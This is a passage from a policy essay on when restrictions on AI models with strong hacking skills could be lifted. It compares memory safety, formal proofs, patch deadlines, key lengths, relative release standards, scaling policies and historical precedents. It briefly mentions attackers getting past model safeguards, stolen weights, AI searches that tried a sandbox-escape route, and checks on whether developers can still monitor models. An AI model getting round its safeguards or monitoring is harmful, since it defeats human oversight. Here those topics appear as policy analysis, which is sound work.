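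Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea to software. Most browsers and operating systems are written in C and C++, where a mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. An attacker can often use this to take control. Rust and other memory-safe languages check for such mistakes and either refuse to build the program or stop it when one occurs. According to Tamindir, 97 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, including 77 of the 108 high-severity ones, arose because the browser kept using memory it had already given up. Rust would prevent most errors of this kind, however skilled the person or model looking for them.

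Organisations can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all their existing code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google mostly left the old code alone and wrote new code in safer languages. But the old code still contains flaws, and Mozilla says it cannot stop all other work to replace decades of C++.

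The guarantee also has gaps inside memory-safe programs. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems separately on one computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but controlling hardware requires working with raw memory addresses, so the language lets programmers turn off its checks in passages they mark as unsafe. The flaw was in one of those passages and allowed a customer's system to write to the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily use this to crash the host computer, though Mythos Preview could not build an exploit that took it over.

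The guarantee therefore covers a program only as far as someone has checked its unsafe sections by other means. It also does not cover mistakes about what to trust. Mozilla Hacks describes a flaw that let a hijacked web page pass any image to a more privileged part of Firefox as desktop wallpaper. If the image decoder also had a flaw, the page could use it to escape the sandbox. Passing the image breaks no memory-safety rule, so no compiler would reject it.

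Design changes can sometimes remove this other sort of mistake too. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering the templates from which objects in its privileged code inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the templates so that nothing could alter them, instead of repairing each case separately. When the team later read the records of its AI searches, it found that the models had tried this route many times and that the frozen templates had stopped them. This is unusually direct evidence for such a defence, because Mozilla built it before the models that tested it existed.

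### What a proof covers

Formal verification goes further than a memory-safe language by using mathematics to prove that a program does what its specification describes. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as the specification requires, so seL4 has none of the memory errors that affect other kernels. Later proofs show that a correctly configured seL4 prevents one program from changing another's data without permission.

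An American military research programme tested this by rebuilding the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4. Professional hackers with access to the part that ran the camera tried and failed to reach the flight controls. The same proof would apply to a stronger attacker, because it covers every sequence of inputs, not only those that somebody has thought of.

But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Researchers later removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors. The proofs still assume correct hardware, and in 2018 the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed that common processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which seL4's proofs do not cover. The specification can also be wrong, in which case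 a program that meets it will still do the wrong thing.

Attackers therefore have good reason to look for flaws in the parts of a system that the proof does not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code exchanged data with ordinary code, the rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Firefox isolates some outside code and checks the values it returns, but Mythos Preview found a similar gap in one of those checks.

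The main limit on verification has been the labour it requires. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, and a browser has thousands of times as much code. If AI models learn to write such proofs with little human labour, verification could cover far more software. A computer can check a finished proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that wrote it, but somebody would still have to decide what each program should do. For now, verification suits small components that separate other systems, such as the barrier between a hospital's office network and its ventilators.

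### Protection against any airborne pathogen

In biology, the nearest equivalent is the respirator. It filters particles by size and electric charge, so the genes of any virus they carry don't affect how well it works. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 respirator cuts the particles its wearer inhales to a tenth, and a reusable full-face respirator to a fiftieth. A government could set an absolute threshold of, for example, one full-face respirator for every worker who keeps hospitals, power and food supplies running.

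An attacker with a better model could not design a virus that passes through the filter more easily than other particles of the same size. The attacker might, however, design one that needs fewer particles to cause an infection. A common simplified model of airborne infection gives the probability of infection, *P*, as:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*d*/*k*)

Here *d* is the amount of virus inhaled and *k* is a typical infectious amount. Without protection, a worker who inhales the typical amount has a 63% chance of infection. An N95 respirator lowers this to about 10%. If an attacker made the virus ten times as infectious, the chance with an N95 would return to 63%, while a full-face mask would hold it to about 18%. The protection a filter gives therefore depends on the attacker's skill, even though how well it filters does not. A large enough margin of protection can compensate if there is a natural limit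 to how infectious a virus can become.

A mask also protects people only while they wear it, and a virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could infect many people before anyone handed out masks. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps in buildings avoid that problem because they run all the time, but they protect people less well at close range. None of these measures would stop a pathogen that spreads through food, touch or insects.

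### Standards measured in days

Most organisations cannot prove their software correct, so regulators usually set performance standards instead. Compliance is easy to check because it depends on simple facts, such as whether a company installed a patch within two weeks.

Australia's Essential Eight shows how such standards become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, introduced these eight basic measures in 2017. They include patching, backups and logins that require more than a password. A maturity model grades how well an organisation carries them out, with level three the highest. The agency rewrote the model in 2021 so that each level corresponded to a more skilled type of attacker. In November 2023 it tightened level one, cutting the time allowed to patch browsers, office programs and similar software from a month to two weeks. It also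 extended the 48-hour deadline for patching internet-connected services, which had applied only when a working exploit existed, to any flaw that the supplier rated as critical.

A company that patched its browsers in three weeks could therefore meet level one in October 2023 and fail it in December without changing anything. Attackers had become faster, and the agency reported in the same month that they exploited about one in five critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. The revision also gave organisations at level two more time to patch operating systems on less exposed machines, because they could not speed up everything at once.

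The agency chose the number of days in each version of the model by considering what attackers could do at the time. Each threshold looks absolute because it names no particular attacker, but the agency accounts for attackers' abilities when it revises the number. If attackers can now compromise a system within hours, as Verizon reports, even 48 hours may be too long.

A time limit can also become impossible to meet. The policy of radare2 is to fix and disclose every known vulnerability in less than 24 hours, which was already ambitious for a hobby project with one maintainer before it received 372 reports in one night. The number of days a patch takes also doesn't show how much attackers can learn in that time. Thomas describes Mozilla's plan to schedule some repairs by layer of defence, so that attackers can't see fixes for both page-level flaws and sandbox escapes while few users have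 installed them. This could make users safer without shortening the average patching time.

### Standards measured in bits

Cryptographers have handled ageing better. In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit keys have about 72 quadrillion possible values. Computers soon became fast enough to make this look weak. In 1996 seven specialists, including Schneier, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

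Today's usual minimum key length is 128 bits. An attacker with a billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, could try every 56-bit key in less than a thousandth of a second but would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so cryptographers could choose a margin larger than any foreseeable improvement in computers. By contrast, cutting the time limit for patching from 48 hours to 24 is expensive for a hospital and barely hinders an attacker who needs only a few hours.

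Even a large safety margin protects only against the kind of progress its designers expected. RSA, a method for exchanging keys and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Faster computers and better mathematics both weakened it, so recommended key lengths rose from 512 bits to 1,024 and then 2,048. No practical key length would be enough against a large quantum computer.

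Standards bodies deal with this by setting expiry dates. NIST told federal users to stop creating signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013, although nobody had publicly broken one. A readiness standard for AI could work the same way, so that an organisation would stop counting as prepared after a set month unless someone renewed the finding. Choosing the date would be harder for AI, because cryptographers could rely on decades of fairly steady growth in computing power, whereas AI models' skill at building exploits jumped within two months.

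### What a fixed standard can certify

A fixed standard is most useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. To test whether Mythos Preview is safe to release, for example, a government could give it a set budget and let it attack a representative sample of up-to-date systems. If the model rarely got in, and did little damage when it did, releasing it would add little to what attackers could achieve. That result would still hold if a stronger model appeared.

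But what a fixed model can do depends partly on how it is used. Lyptus Research got more from GPT-5.3 Codex by giving it more tokens, and Mozilla got more from the same models once it had built a better testing system. The test would therefore need a safety margin, as cryptographic key lengths do. The government might allow ten times the budget that criminals are likely to spend, or test with a stronger model than the one it plans to release. It would also have to repeat the test as software changed, because a result for Firefox 159 does not cover the version that replaces it two weeks later. The sample would have to include the systems that are hardest to patch, because a good result without them would be little evidence that hospitals were secure.

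The same test cannot show that defences are ready for a later model. Only guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's skill will still apply, and only as far as their assumptions hold. For example, a water utility with mechanical relief valves and disconnected backups is ready for the next model's attempts to burst its tanks or delete its records, but it must keep comparing its defences against customer data theft with the tools attackers have at the time.

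## Relative thresholds of readiness

A water utility that compares its defences with attackers' current tools is using a relative threshold. Developers and governments could make the comparison in at least four ways:

- Frontier standard: the strongest model that defences can withstand is at least as capable as the newest frontier model.
- Attacker standard: the strongest model that defences can withstand is at least as capable as the best model attackers can obtain.
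- Speed standard: defenders take less time to fix a flaw than attackers take to exploit it.
- Marginal-risk standard: the risk with a release, minus the risk without it, is no more than a tolerated amount.

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is possible with existing models and tools, so it can be small even when defences are poor. If attackers already have a model that can shut down hospitals, releasing another like it adds little risk. The marginal-risk standard therefore measures whether a restriction still helps, not whether defences are ready.

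### What testers would have to measure

To apply the frontier standard, testers must attack well-defended systems with the newest model while its safeguards are off. Only the developer and the testers it admits can do this. OpenAI already makes a similar judgement about its own models. Its *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". If a model earns this rating, defences fail the frontier standard. OpenAI gave the rating to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and to GPT-6 Cyber in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

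Part of the attacker standard is easier to test, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try it. But attackers may also have stolen a closed model or found a way past its safeguards, and usually only the developer or an intelligence agency could find that out. The standard must also cover models that attackers could obtain after a release. Otherwise a developer could show that defences withstand every available model, then invalidate that finding by releasing a stronger one.

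Testers could also check whether defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one, a claim Toner only partly accepts. One team would defend a network with the newer model while another attacked it with the older one. The result would apply only to organisations that had installed the newer defences.

For the speed standard, security companies and government agencies already record when attackers exploit a flaw and when organisations repair it. The records miss unnoticed attacks, so they make defenders look faster than they are. They can be used to measure both the time between an attacker's first use of a flaw and its repair, and the number of flaws that attackers exploit in a year.

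Marginal risk is the hardest to measure, because testers must estimate what would have happened without the release. They can give one group the new model and another the best existing tools, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task. The result depends heavily on which tools the comparison group uses. In AISI's virus-recovery study, for example, the model group's advantage might have been much smaller if the comparison group had used a model released a few months earlier instead of only the internet.

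### The standards applied to mid-2026

In July 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, while anyone could download GLM-5.2. The table covers two possible releases at that time: general access to Mythos Preview, assuming that attackers could get past its safeguards, and a second open-weight model about as capable as GLM-5.2. The facts come from published tests and records, but the eight verdicts are inferences from them, not findings by a developer or testing body.

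| Standard | Facts in mid-2026 | Inferred verdict on Mythos Preview | Inferred verdict on a second GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | Wait | Wait |
| Attacker | The open-weight model Kimi K3 built no complete Chrome exploits but finished a simulated network attack once in ten attempts | Wait | Release if only browsers matter; wait if weak networks matter |
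| Speed | Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws under attack in 2025, and attackers could strike within hours | Wait | Wait |
| Marginal risk | Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than any open-weight model, while a second GLM-5.2 would have duplicated an existing one | Wait | Release |

All four standards count against releasing Mythos Preview, which could do much that attackers' existing tools could not. They give different results for the second open-weight model. A government using the frontier or speed standard would withhold it because defences were inadequate, while one using the marginal risk standard would allow it because withholding it would not have made them adequate.

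The choice of measurement could also change whether a government judges defenders to be fast enough. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 showed no growth in the number of flaws attackers exploited, so a government that counted those flaws could decide that defenders were keeping up, while one that measured how long repairs took would decide that they were weeks behind.

The marginal-risk case for restricting Mythos Preview weakened within a month. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, anyone could download a model that built complete exploits. General access to Mythos Preview would then have added less risk than in July, although hospitals were no better defended.

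Comparison with other models can also determine when a restriction starts. *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, from the software industry trade body BSA, proposes that developers voluntarily release a model in phases if it enables "substantially more sophisticated vulnerability discovery and exploitation than other available models". The proposal would have covered Mythos Preview in April. It might not cover an equally capable model released a week after Mythos Preview became generally available, because the new model would not be substantially ahead.

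*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, instead bases access on a model's own cyber capabilities. It suggests promoting access to lower-risk capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying higher-risk ones to everyone except selected defenders. A second, equally capable model would face the same limits as the first unless somebody moved the boundaries between these levels. Developers could not escape a restriction by copying each other, but they might keep withholding capabilities that attackers already had.

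### Standards for different classes of attacker

"The best model attackers can obtain" is different for a teenager than for a foreign intelligence agency. A standard can allow for this by specifying which attackers defences must stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, does so for companies protecting model weights from theft. It divides attackers into five classes by the resources they can spend on one operation and defines a security level for each.

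| Security level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
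| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets are fixed, but AI changes what attackers can do with them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so an amateur with $1,000 could pay for five. The amateur would need to get the model without its safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack. But if such models became freely available, a company might need much stronger defences to stop the same amateur. A company could therefore fall from SL2 to SL1, or below it, even if its defences stayed the same.

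Weight security also affects whether society's defences meet the attacker standard. If someone steals the newest model, the best model attackers can obtain becomes the frontier model, and defenders lose any lead they had. Ordinary criminals would benefit too, unless the thieves kept the weights to themselves.

A government could use similar classes for the defences of hospitals or water utilities. It might require every hospital to withstand a ten-person criminal group, and rely on intelligence agencies and the threat of retaliation to deal with hostile states. Few hospitals could pay for protection against a state's best hackers, so a single standard covering every attacker would probably keep restrictions in place indefinitely. But this division works only if criminals cannot use AI to do what previously required a state agency.

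Security requirements can depend on international agreements as well as technology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, also includes recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic thinks the model's developer would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible system for enforcing the recommendations. Once models can automate AI research, developers inside such a system would not need to treat each other as threats. If a powerful state joined and kept to the rules, the security requirement could fall even if no company had improved its defences.

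### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained an absolute promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

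Anthropic justifies this in version 3.4, which took effect in July, by arguing that if one company paused to improve safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. This argument concerns total risk across the industry, so it supports weaker requirements only if the company's restraint would do little to reduce that risk.

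An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all competitors at the same level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it can.
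- If one competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers hacking itself, so none of them sets a requirement based on Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software. In the appendix, Anthropic also doesn't promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and clarified in April that it remained free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

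Competitors' behaviour can therefore raise Anthropic's requirements as well as lower them. A company with careful rivals must keep up with them, while a company with careless rivals has no comparable obligation. The policy does require openness when Anthropic uses carelessness elsewhere as a reason to proceed. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report concludes that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, and the company justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must include four further things:

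- a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors
- an account of how that comparison affected its decision
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company also promises to "acknowledge when we view certain models as posing significant risks in absolute terms". This prevents a low marginal risk from hiding a high total one, but it does not set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop.

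OpenAI's equivalent, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower but explicitly allows a reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

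The requirement to remain more protective partly limits a race to weaken safeguards. Two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, so they could not keep undercutting each other if both followed the rule. But both could reduce their safeguards to just above those of a third company that did not follow it. If that company released open-weight models whose users could remove every safeguard, only the condition on overall risk would prevent a large reduction.

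Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. Verification is also a problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that the company makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position could seldom rigorously confirm that a competitor's safeguards were weaker. Anthropic likewise expects that it will often lack the information to know which of its three situations applies.

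OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, the company asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a series of slightly better models cannot raise that baseline. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the current risk from other developers' models, so the level of protection it requires can change as that risk changes.

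These rules may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company was still using the framework's Critical rating in November. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep.

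### Small increases that add up

A limit on marginal risk can permit a large increase in total risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the previous baseline. If the original risk is 1, the final risk is:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If a limit allows each release to be up to 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases could raise the risk by about 63%, and fifteen could more than double it. A developer could also get a very capable model past such a limit by releasing several intermediate versions first. Different developers could produce the same result without planning it, since each could correctly say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last one somebody else had released.

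Measurement errors compound too. OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. If testers estimate that each release raises the risk by 5% when it really raises it by 8%, ten releases raise it by 116%, rather than the 63% they would expect.

A cumulative limit addresses the problem by measuring every increase from one fixed date. With a limit of 20%, developers could make three releases of this kind, which would raise the risk by about 16% in total. A fourth would bring the total increase to about 22%, so they would have to wait. The limit must cover the whole industry. If five developers each had their own allowance of 20% and used all of it in turn, the total risk would rise by 149%.

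Defenders can make further releases possible by reducing the risk. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, each cycle multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. After ten cycles the risk would be about 2% lower than at the start. Unlike a limit on each release, a cumulative limit therefore ties the pace of releases to the pace of defensive work.

Someone still has to divide the risk allowance among competing companies, and no developer can enforce it on the others. If a developer outside the agreement released a dangerous open-weight model, that model alone could use up the whole allowance. Every company in the agreement would then have to stop, even if stopping did little to reduce the risk. The limit would correctly indicate that society was in danger but would be a poor guide to what the remaining companies should do. Total risk also can't be estimated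 nearly as precisely as percentages like these suggest, particularly in biology, where there have been too few attacks to estimate their frequency.

### Keeping pace while losses grow

Defenders can also hold their position relative to attackers while the damage increases. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks on hospitals in a year and defences stop 99% of them, so 100 succeed. The next year, AI lets criminals attempt 40,000 and better defences stop 99.5%, so 200 succeed. A government that looked only at the share of attacks stopped would conclude that defences had improved, even though twice as many attacks succeeded.

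The speed standard has the same weakness. As the Qualys records showed, organisations can close each case as fast as before and still fall behind when the number of cases grows.

An absolute minimum would limit the harm itself, regardless of whether defenders are ahead of attackers. For hospitals, the limit could be a maximum number of attacks a year that interrupt patient care. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm in fixed terms, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That level suits a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid, but it is far too high to protect patients who could die because their hospital's records are unavailable.

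A very low limit causes a different problem, because criminals were already shutting down hospitals before frontier models could help them. A limit of zero would force governments to restrict AI indefinitely because of attacks that did not involve it. They could instead set the maximum at the losses from a fixed year, such as 2025. Hospitals would have to report attacks under consistent rules. Otherwise, more reporting would look like more harm, and a hospital that concealed an attack would make defences look ready.

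### When the frontier is secret

The frontier standard is useful only if someone outside the developer knows what the newest model can do. Developers use models internally before announcing them, and Anthropic's results on attacks against Chrome and other software came from a model it had not released. If outsiders tested defences only against announced models, they could declare the defences ready when a stronger model already existed.

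Outside testing is the most direct answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess the company's models and safety systems from inside. The arrangements cover secure on-site work, disputes with OpenAI, assessors' conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. The assessments concern safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Assessing whether hospitals could withstand the model would need further tests, such as AISI's attacks on simulated networks.

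Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They may see almost everything it has removed from the public version, and they publish their disagreements. But a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that meets the threshold for automating AI research and withholds important information from the public. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but did not meet that threshold would not by itself make a review compulsory.

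A common measure of progress could show outsiders how far ahead a secret model was without giving them access to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. He published some of OpenAI's internal scores to encourage others to do the same. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's score on a logarithmic scale fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell.

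Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Scores depend on the text used in the test and on how each model divides it into tokens, so developers would need to agree on both. Google DeepMind researchers added that a model with a low score is not necessarily accurate. Skills such as building exploits can also appear suddenly, so cyber defenders could infer from a small fall in perplexity that a model had improved, but not that it could now break into their browsers.

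Outside testing and shared scores also depend on cooperation. A state that built a frontier model in secret would be unlikely to let outsiders test it or to publish its perplexity. A claim that defences withstand frontier models can therefore cover only the models that testers know about, and whoever makes the claim should name them.

### Combining a minimum with a margin

Without an absolute minimum, defences could be judged ready because of a favourable comparison even while losses grew. But the minimum can become outdated as attackers improve. A relative margin addresses this by requiring defences to withstand something stronger than attackers currently have. A government could require both before declaring defences ready.

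OpenAI has proposed a combination of this kind for developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They would first be tested on whether they could still monitor what a model was doing. The proposal concerns human control of AI rather than hospitals' defences against criminals, but the same structure could be used for either.

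For hospitals, a government might set an absolute minimum by testing accurate copies of 100 hospital networks and allowing no more than two to lose systems needed for patient care. The networks would have to meet this minimum against the model being considered for release, since attackers could obtain it after release, and against the best model attackers might get from anyone else within three months. The three months are the relative margin, which gives defenders time to respond before attackers overtake them.

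Suppose the model under consideration disables one hospital in the test. A newer model, which testers use to represent what attackers may have in three months, disables nine. The defences meet the minimum today but not the margin. The hospitals then separate their patient-care systems from their office networks, and in a second test the newer model disables only two. But if the second test takes place six months after the first, attackers' tools will have improved, and testers will need a stronger model to represent the next three months. Hospitals that repaired only the flaws found in the first test could fail again.

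The government also needs to ask whether withholding the model still protects anyone. If the hospitals fail but attackers already have an equally capable model, the low marginal risk may be a good reason to end the restriction, which would let defenders use the model too. Describing that reason as a finding that defences are ready would be misleading and might lead the government to stop paying for the remaining repairs.

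The larger the margin, the closer the combined standard is to the frontier standard rather than the attacker standard. With no margin, defences only have to withstand what attackers could obtain immediately after the release. If open-weight models are five months behind, a five-month margin requires defences to withstand roughly what the newest frontier model can do today. A three-month margin leaves less time for repairs than a five-month one if a developer publishes a powerful model early, but defenders are more likely to meet it.

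## How temporary restrictions become indefinite

A government that tests hospitals' defences against ever stronger models can lift its restrictions only if the defences improve faster than the models do. Restrictions meant to be temporary can therefore last indefinitely without anyone deciding that they should. This can happen in at least four ways, under conditions that developers and governments partly control.

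### Four routes to an indefinite restriction

The most direct way a temporary restriction can become indefinite is for the standard for lifting it to rise with each new model. If a developer promises to widen access once defences can withstand its newest model, defences must meet a new test each time it builds another. Defenders who begin behind will stay behind unless they improve faster than models do. The problem disappears if the developer names a particular model that defences must withstand, or if models stop getting much better at attacking.

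Restriction can also continue when restrictions on new models replace those on earlier ones, as in a rolling restriction. This happens only if each new model arrives before the wait for earlier ones ends and is dangerous enough to need its own wait.

Another route depends on who has to prove what. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to break into one well-defended system, but they cannot show that it is safe by failing to do so. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly:

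*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, in which case criminals who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. Testers would need 30,000 failed attempts to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, and even then the result would cover only the methods they had tried. A developer can meet a stated limit such as 1% but cannot prove that there is no danger, so a restriction would never end under a rule that demands such proof.

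Some American officials have wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do. Drug trials do end, because regulators accept a measured risk in return for a measured benefit. Open-weight models would have the most trouble passing such a test, because users can remove the safeguards that a government could take into account when judging a closed model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the bar for releasing an open model could be prohibitively high.

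Finally, defenders may need the restricted model to prepare, in which case withholding it delays the readiness that would justify releasing it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes than technology companies are. Project Glasswing does not cover the American government's own software, which only the government can repair. Other defenders cannot afford Mythos, which is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models.

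This route matters only where defenders cannot prepare without the model. A hospital does not need Mythos to disconnect its backups, and other people can build tools for it. Ee and Kraprayoon describe an American health research programme that is investing more than $40 million in automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulated hospitals to test the tools. A developer can also use a restricted model on other people's behalf. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel for flaws and preparing patches, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

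Restrictions are more likely to become indefinite in biology than in software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software companies to patch their own code with Mythos. Vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. A government that waited for perfect resilience would never relax its restrictions, even if AI stopped improving.

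### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, barred any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses were in place. Congress wanted the safeguards first because reactors that generate electricity can also make plutonium for bombs.

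The American government had already proposed some in the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control dangerous atomic facilities and inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

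The restriction did not stop other countries from learning how to build bombs and reactors. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress loosened the Act in 1951 to let the United States share some information about reactors and nuclear materials under strict conditions, although nobody had agreed on any international safeguards. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the secret no longer belonged to the United States alone, and proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses. Britain was already building a nuclear power station, and the Soviet Union connected one to its grid in June 1954. American companies risked losing a new industry because of restrictions on knowledge that their competitors already had.

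Congress never made the declaration. Instead, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the condition with one the United States could apply country by country. A foreign government had to sign an agreement guaranteeing it would not use American help to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian plants, was not founded until 1957.

The original restriction lasted eight years and ended because Congress changed the condition for lifting it. Congress had first demanded safeguards, and the promises of peaceful use it later accepted were a weaker protection. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

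The burden of proof explains much of the delay, because the bar stayed in place by default and nobody could satisfy Congress without Soviet consent. Replacement also contributed, because the 1954 Act opened up civilian reactors but kept weapon designs secret, including those for the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had developed in the meantime. The standard shows less sign of having receded, since the condition did not depend on how powerful the newest weapon was. The deadlock came mainly from disagreements about vetoes, inspection and who should disarm first, not from a lack of reactor knowledge.

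### GPS Selective Availability

A later American restriction ended as planned. From March 1990 the Department of Defense degraded the GPS signals available to civilians to stop enemies from using them to guide weapons accurately, a practice called Selective Availability. The satellites broadcast small errors, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors.

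The restriction soon hampered American soldiers. The military did not have enough of its own receivers for the Gulf War and gave many troops civilian ones, so it switched the errors off during the war. Civilians also learned to correct the errors. A station at a precisely known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for shipping, to correct errors that another part of the government had introduced.

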